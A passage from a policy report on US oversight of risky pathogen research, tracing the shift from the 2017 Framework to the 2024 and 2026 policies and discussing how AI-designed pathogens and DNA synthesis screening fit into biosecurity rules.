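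They can also point to the rules that already apply. Laboratories that hold select agents must register with the government, write safety and security plans, and accept inspections. Institutions must assess certain experiments for dual use and draw up plans to reduce the risks. NIH makes its funding conditional on following its containment rules for work with altered genetic material. The two flu projects that the Review Group approved were already subject to both the select agent and dual use rules.

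Critics answer that those rules leave the same kinds of gaps. The select agent and dual use policies rely on lists of agents, and every agent on the dual use list is also a select agent, so the second list adds no pathogens. The lists also change slowly. HHS officials told GAO that adding a newly emerged virus such as SARS-CoV-2 would burden the clinics and laboratories that diagnose and treat patients. The law lets HHS waive the requirements in an emergency, but for no more than 60 days. A pandemic virus may therefore stay off the list just as many laboratories start working with it. American inspectors also have little authority over a laboratory in Wuhan.

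Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, makes a more political version of the case. In May 2021 Fauci told the Senate that NIH had never funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan institute. Paul (2026), *Opening Statement of Chairman Rand Paul*, complains that officials later defended this claim by saying that "only the government's narrowest regulatory definition counted". Paul accuses Fauci of describing the benefits of the research in the broadest terms and its scope in the narrowest. The two men were partly arguing about what "gain-of-function" means. In everyday use, the term covers any experiment that gives a virus a new ability, but most such experiments involved nothing close to an ePPP as the Framework defined it.

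The critics' case for a wider definition is stronger than the virologists' case against it. Virologists object mainly to the burden of a full review, but a wider definition need not send every project to one. NIAID's staff questioned EcoHealth about its Southeast Asia grant and reached a decision in a week. People outside the funding institute could make similar quick checks against a written standard, covering many more projects without delaying most of them for long. Virologists would still have good reason to object if the government widened the definition without providing the staff to make those checks quickly. The government adopted wider definitions in the policies that replaced the Framework.

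## The 2024 and 2026 policies that replaced the Framework, and what they say about AI

OSTP, the White House science office, released a policy in May 2024 that was to replace the Framework a year later. The day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered another policy to replace it. The second policy, dated July 20, 2026, is now in force. It bars federal money for some experiments that the Framework allowed after review, but as of early December 2026 the government does not appear to have set up the body that is supposed to review the doubtful cases.

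### The 2024 policy

The 2024 policy merged the rules for dual use research with those for pandemic pathogens and divided the research they covered into two categories. Category 1 was dual use research of concern, which the policy expanded from the 15 agents and toxins in the older rules to all select agents and many other pathogens that call for high containment. Category 2 was research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPPs), the successors to the Framework's ePPPs.

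A PEPP still had to be capable of wide and uncontrollable spread among people, but it no longer had to be highly virulent, only likely to cause "moderate to severe disease". The NSABB had proposed a similar standard in 2023. Weakening people's existing immunity to a pathogen now also counted as an enhancement. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times that work on extinct pathogens, which scientists can revive by rebuilding their genomes, would draw the highest level of scrutiny.

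OSTP also defined "reasonably anticipated", the phrase GAO had faulted. An outcome was reasonably anticipated if experts in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", even if they were far from sure. Outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely did not count. A project with a 10 percent chance of producing a PEPP would presumably have needed review.

*NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) describes how NIH planned to apply the policy. The researcher's institution would assess the project, assign it to Category 1, Category 2, or neither, and send NIH its reasoning with a plan for reducing the risks. NIH would have to confirm the category and approve the plan before the work could proceed. Only Category 2 projects would still need department-level review, in which an HHS committee would also have to approve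 the project. NIH would then make the funding decision, as it had under the Framework.

The policy's guidance on in silico research, which is done entirely by computer, was only advice, and institutions faced no penalty for ignoring it. It encouraged them to oversee such research, whoever paid for it, if it could produce computational models that directly enable someone to design a PEPP or a new agent or toxin.

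Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the new rules would send more studies to special review but were narrower than a proposal from the year before. Marc Lipsitch, who had criticized the Framework from the start, gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance but was disappointed at how little the government would tell the public about the risky work.

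### Executive Order 14292 and the suspended projects

On May 5, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy and suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research in the meantime. OSTP missed the deadline by more than ten months.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) could not say whether research covered by the 2024 policy still fell under the policies it was meant to replace during that time. If it did, the P3CO Review Group still had a role. ASPR lists no reviews from 2025, so the question may never have come up in practice.

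The suspension had more effect. NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them involving tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so few specialists regard it as a likely source of a pandemic. Other suspended projects studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses, without using pathogens directly. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) wrote to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organizations, arguing that the suspensions were holding back treatments and diagnostic tests (ASM, 2025).

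According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Lipsitch had cautiously supported the order when it came out, while other experts warned that its vague wording could stop low-risk studies with high potential benefits. The tuberculosis and antibody projects suggest the warning was sound.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The new policy bars federal funding for DGOF research, which the United States Government (2026) defines with a two-part test. The research must seek or achieve one of seven outcomes, or carry a "substantial risk" of achieving one. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an uncontrolled outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system cannot function properly. The seven outcomes are:

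1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life
2. disrupting a useful immune response to the agent, or a vaccine against it
3. making the agent resistant to drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
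6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent

The list closely matches the seven effects for which HHS had asked for extra care under the Framework, and most of its wording goes back to the government's 2012 policy on dual use research. Reviewers used to look harder at a project with one of these effects but could still approve it, whereas now such a project cannot receive federal money if it also meets the second part of the test.

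The policy also applies to any biological agent, including those that harm only animals or crops, whereas the Framework covered only potential human pandemic pathogens. At least one of the two flu projects that the Review Group accepted in 2018 would probably be ineligible today, because its purpose was to find changes that could let a flu virus cause a pandemic.

The ban is not absolute, because a footnote to the definition calls for weighing a project's contribution to vaccines and other medical countermeasures against the possible harm. Someone must therefore still balance risks and benefits, as the Review Group did, but the policy does not specify how much benefit would put a project outside the ban.

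### From attestation to audit

Before applying for federal funds, the lead researcher must decide whether the proposed work is DGOF or "potential DGOF", and attest to this in writing. Potential DGOF is research that "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes and to serious harm. If the work may be either, the researcher and a review committee at the institution do an initial risk-benefit analysis. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. An official at the institution also certifies that the application is accurate.

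The funding agency checks the attestations and looks for risky work that researchers have missed. If it is considering a potential DGOF proposal, it asks the institution for a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, and passes both to the Independent Third-Party Review Body (ITPRB), a single panel for the whole government. The ITPRB should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days for urgent work during a declared emergency or on national security. Its main task is to make sure the project will not become DGOF research, so the institution's plan must include any changes to the experiments needed to prevent that.

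If the agency funds the project, the institution reviews the plan at least once a year. A researcher who finds that any federally funded work may have become DGOF must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. This deadline is clearer than the instruction EcoHealth received about the Wuhan experiments, but it still depends on the laboratory to report itself.

After a violation, a researcher or institution can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for new life sciences funds for up to five years. The government may treat one researcher's violation as the institution's. Award terms must state that compliance is material to payment, which allows for claims under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

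The ITPRB can randomly audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year, in which researchers declare that their work is not potential DGOF. This is the policy's most useful improvement on the Framework, which gave the Review Group no such check on NIAID's referrals. But the policy sets no minimum number of audits, so their effectiveness will depend on the ITPRB's staffing.

The ITPRB must also publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations, excluding sensitive information. This addresses part of the critics' case against the P3CO Review Group. The policy does not require the ITPRB to publish its risk-benefit assessments, or to publish anything before an agency releases funding.

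Like the Review Group, the ITPRB only makes recommendations, and agencies will still make the final funding decision. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya nonetheless wrote in The Wall Street Journal that agencies would no longer be able to grade their own homework, according to 虎嗅网. Bills introduced in both houses of Congress in March 2025 would have gone further by creating an independent board to approve funding as well as review it, according to GAO.

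### Privately funded research

An institution that receives federal life sciences funding must check all its life sciences research against the definitions, whoever pays for it. Each year it must report any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF work to its main federal funder, which may treat the information as proprietary. The policy strongly encourages these institutions to prevent such work but does not forbid it.

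The policy doesn't bind a company that receives no federal funds. The government encourages such a company to adopt similar oversight and warns that failing to do so may affect its chances of federal funding later, but this gives little incentive to a company that doesn't want federal funding. The White House acknowledges that stopping all such research would take new legislation, and it has assigned an interagency group to explore the options.

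### ASPR's remaining role and the missed deadlines

The policy gives ASPR no named role in the reviews, though the agency still runs the public web pages on the subject. ASPR has announced that a federally funded research and development center, an outside organization that does research for the government, will administer the ITPRB to protect its independence. This would separate the reviewers from NIH more than the old arrangement did. But the members may still include government officials, and the policy does not specify whether working for a funding agency counts as a conflict of interest.

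The ITPRB was due by October 18, 2026, 90 days after the policy's date. In early December, ASPR still promised details "at a later date" on its page, which listed no reviews for 2026. No membership list appears to have been published, nor any announcement that the body had begun work.

The policy is inconsistent about when agencies must issue guidance to institutions. One passage gives them 120 days, which ended on November 17, and another gives them 180, which would run to mid-January 2027. NIH does not appear to have issued its guidance yet. Harvard Medical School was still advising its researchers to watch for it in a list of regulatory changes with entries up to November 16.

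The delay most affects the scientists whose work NIH has already stopped. NIH explained in its July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that the suspension would end once the guidance and the review body were both in place. NIH could then process the flagged projects under the new rules. Until then, a tuberculosis project that poses little pandemic risk has no ordinary route to a decision.

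### The case for the policy, and the objections

Supporters think the old system used the wrong test, since a list of pathogens cannot anticipate every dangerous experiment. HHS presents the new approach as based on the possible consequences of the research. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. described the change as "replacing weak oversight with clear, enforceable safeguards". According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, Bhattacharya argues that some research is too risky to pursue at all and that everyone involved, from the laboratory to the funder, should be accountable for spotting it.

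Lipsitch, now at Stanford, shares the aim of tighter control but doubts that the wording will achieve it. He told *Science* that the ways officials could implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, was harsher and thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. She also points out that researchers often run experiments because they cannot predict the results.

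ASM (2026) objects that the definitions are broad, the penalties are high, and the line between DGOF and potential DGOF is ambiguous. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would prefer that the government invest in safer facilities and better training rather than risk prohibiting useful work, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

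The most serious objection concerns the line between the two classes, because it determines whether research is banned or reviewed. The government defines neither "substantial risk" nor the point at which a potential outcome becomes a substantial one. Its definition of "has the potential" repeats the 2024 test of a non-trivial likelihood, which helps to separate potential DGOF from ordinary research but not from DGOF. A cautious university could discourage anything near the line, since a wrong attestation might cost it five years of funding. Good guidance could fix much of this. Supporters are right that a fixed list will miss new threats, but researchers need worked examples before they can consistently apply a test based on consequences.

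### AI-designed pathogens

The 2026 policy treats designing a biological agent differently from making it. Suppose a university team uses an AI model to design a flu virus that would spread more easily between people. The policy prohibits the design work, or the development of the software behind it, only if a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns is involved. If the team then proposes to build the virus, the policy applies just as it would to a virus that scientists had altered by hand.

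| | Framework (2017) | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Work reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an ePPP | Dual use research with listed agents; research on PEPPs | Any of seven outcomes, plus possible serious harm to society |
| Scope | Proposals for HHS funding | Federally funded research; voluntary for other work | Federal funding; funded institutions must also report private work |
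| Reviewer | P3CO Review Group, on referral | Institution and funder; HHS committee for PEPPs | Institution and funder; ITPRB for potential DGOF |
| Publication | ASPR posted brief outcomes | Institutions publish their review procedures | ITPRB names members and reports yearly |
| In silico work | No specific provision | Voluntary oversight of risky models | Design generally allowed; making the agent covered |

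OSTP will also convene an interagency group to monitor developments involving both biology and AI, including in silico research. The 2026 policy gives the group no deadline and no power to review or stop a project. It is looser on AI than the 2024 policy, which encouraged institutions to oversee the riskiest models themselves.

There are good reasons to exclude design from the policy, since a sequence on a computer cannot infect anyone and scientists use the same methods to develop vaccines and drugs. But a design can leave the laboratory as a file, and the policy does not apply to a privately funded group that receives it and builds the agent.

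### The model, the DNA order or the laboratory

Many biosecurity specialists want DNA orders to be checked before work moves from the computer to the laboratory. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and verify the customer's identity. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, were among the signatories of a June 2026 open letter urging Congress to make this screening and record-keeping mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

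The letter, reprinted in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), argues for screening partly because of progress in AI. It states that AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. The signatories call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" but see a real possibility that AI will erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons. They add that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. The AI companies have an interest in placing the control on someone else's product, though the DNA makers who signed would themselves bear the burden.

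On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national screening policy under the same executive order as the ban on DGOF research. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, and keep records for at least eight years. The new machines must not run any job that an approved screening system has not authorized. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

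The policy does not cover buyers who take no federal money, a gap that also weakens the DGOF rules. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law covering every supplier. It also wants the government to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences, which may not closely resemble any known pathogen.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, noted that an attacker could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them. Gronvall noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use and that scientists can alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. Both still regard screening as worthwhile. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen their orders and customers by 2030, though some may still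 not screen even if it meets that goal (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

These gaps are the best argument for starting safeguards earlier, with the AI model. A developer can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge and restrict what it will help with, including for users who never apply for a grant. These restrictions could also block advice on growing or spreading a pathogen, which a DNA supplier would never see. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), treats general-purpose AI models, biological data and specialized biological AI tools as separate subjects for prevention, alongside DNA screening and laboratory rules. However, a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask a model the same question, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

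If Congress legislates on only one of these, screening DNA orders is probably the best choice. Screening can catch a dangerous sequence whichever model designed it, and it interferes little with ordinary science. But it would do little about the research for which HHS created the Framework. The scientists who altered bird flu viruses worked at established institutions and would have passed a customer check. Judging whether their work was worth the danger requires reviewing the experiment itself.
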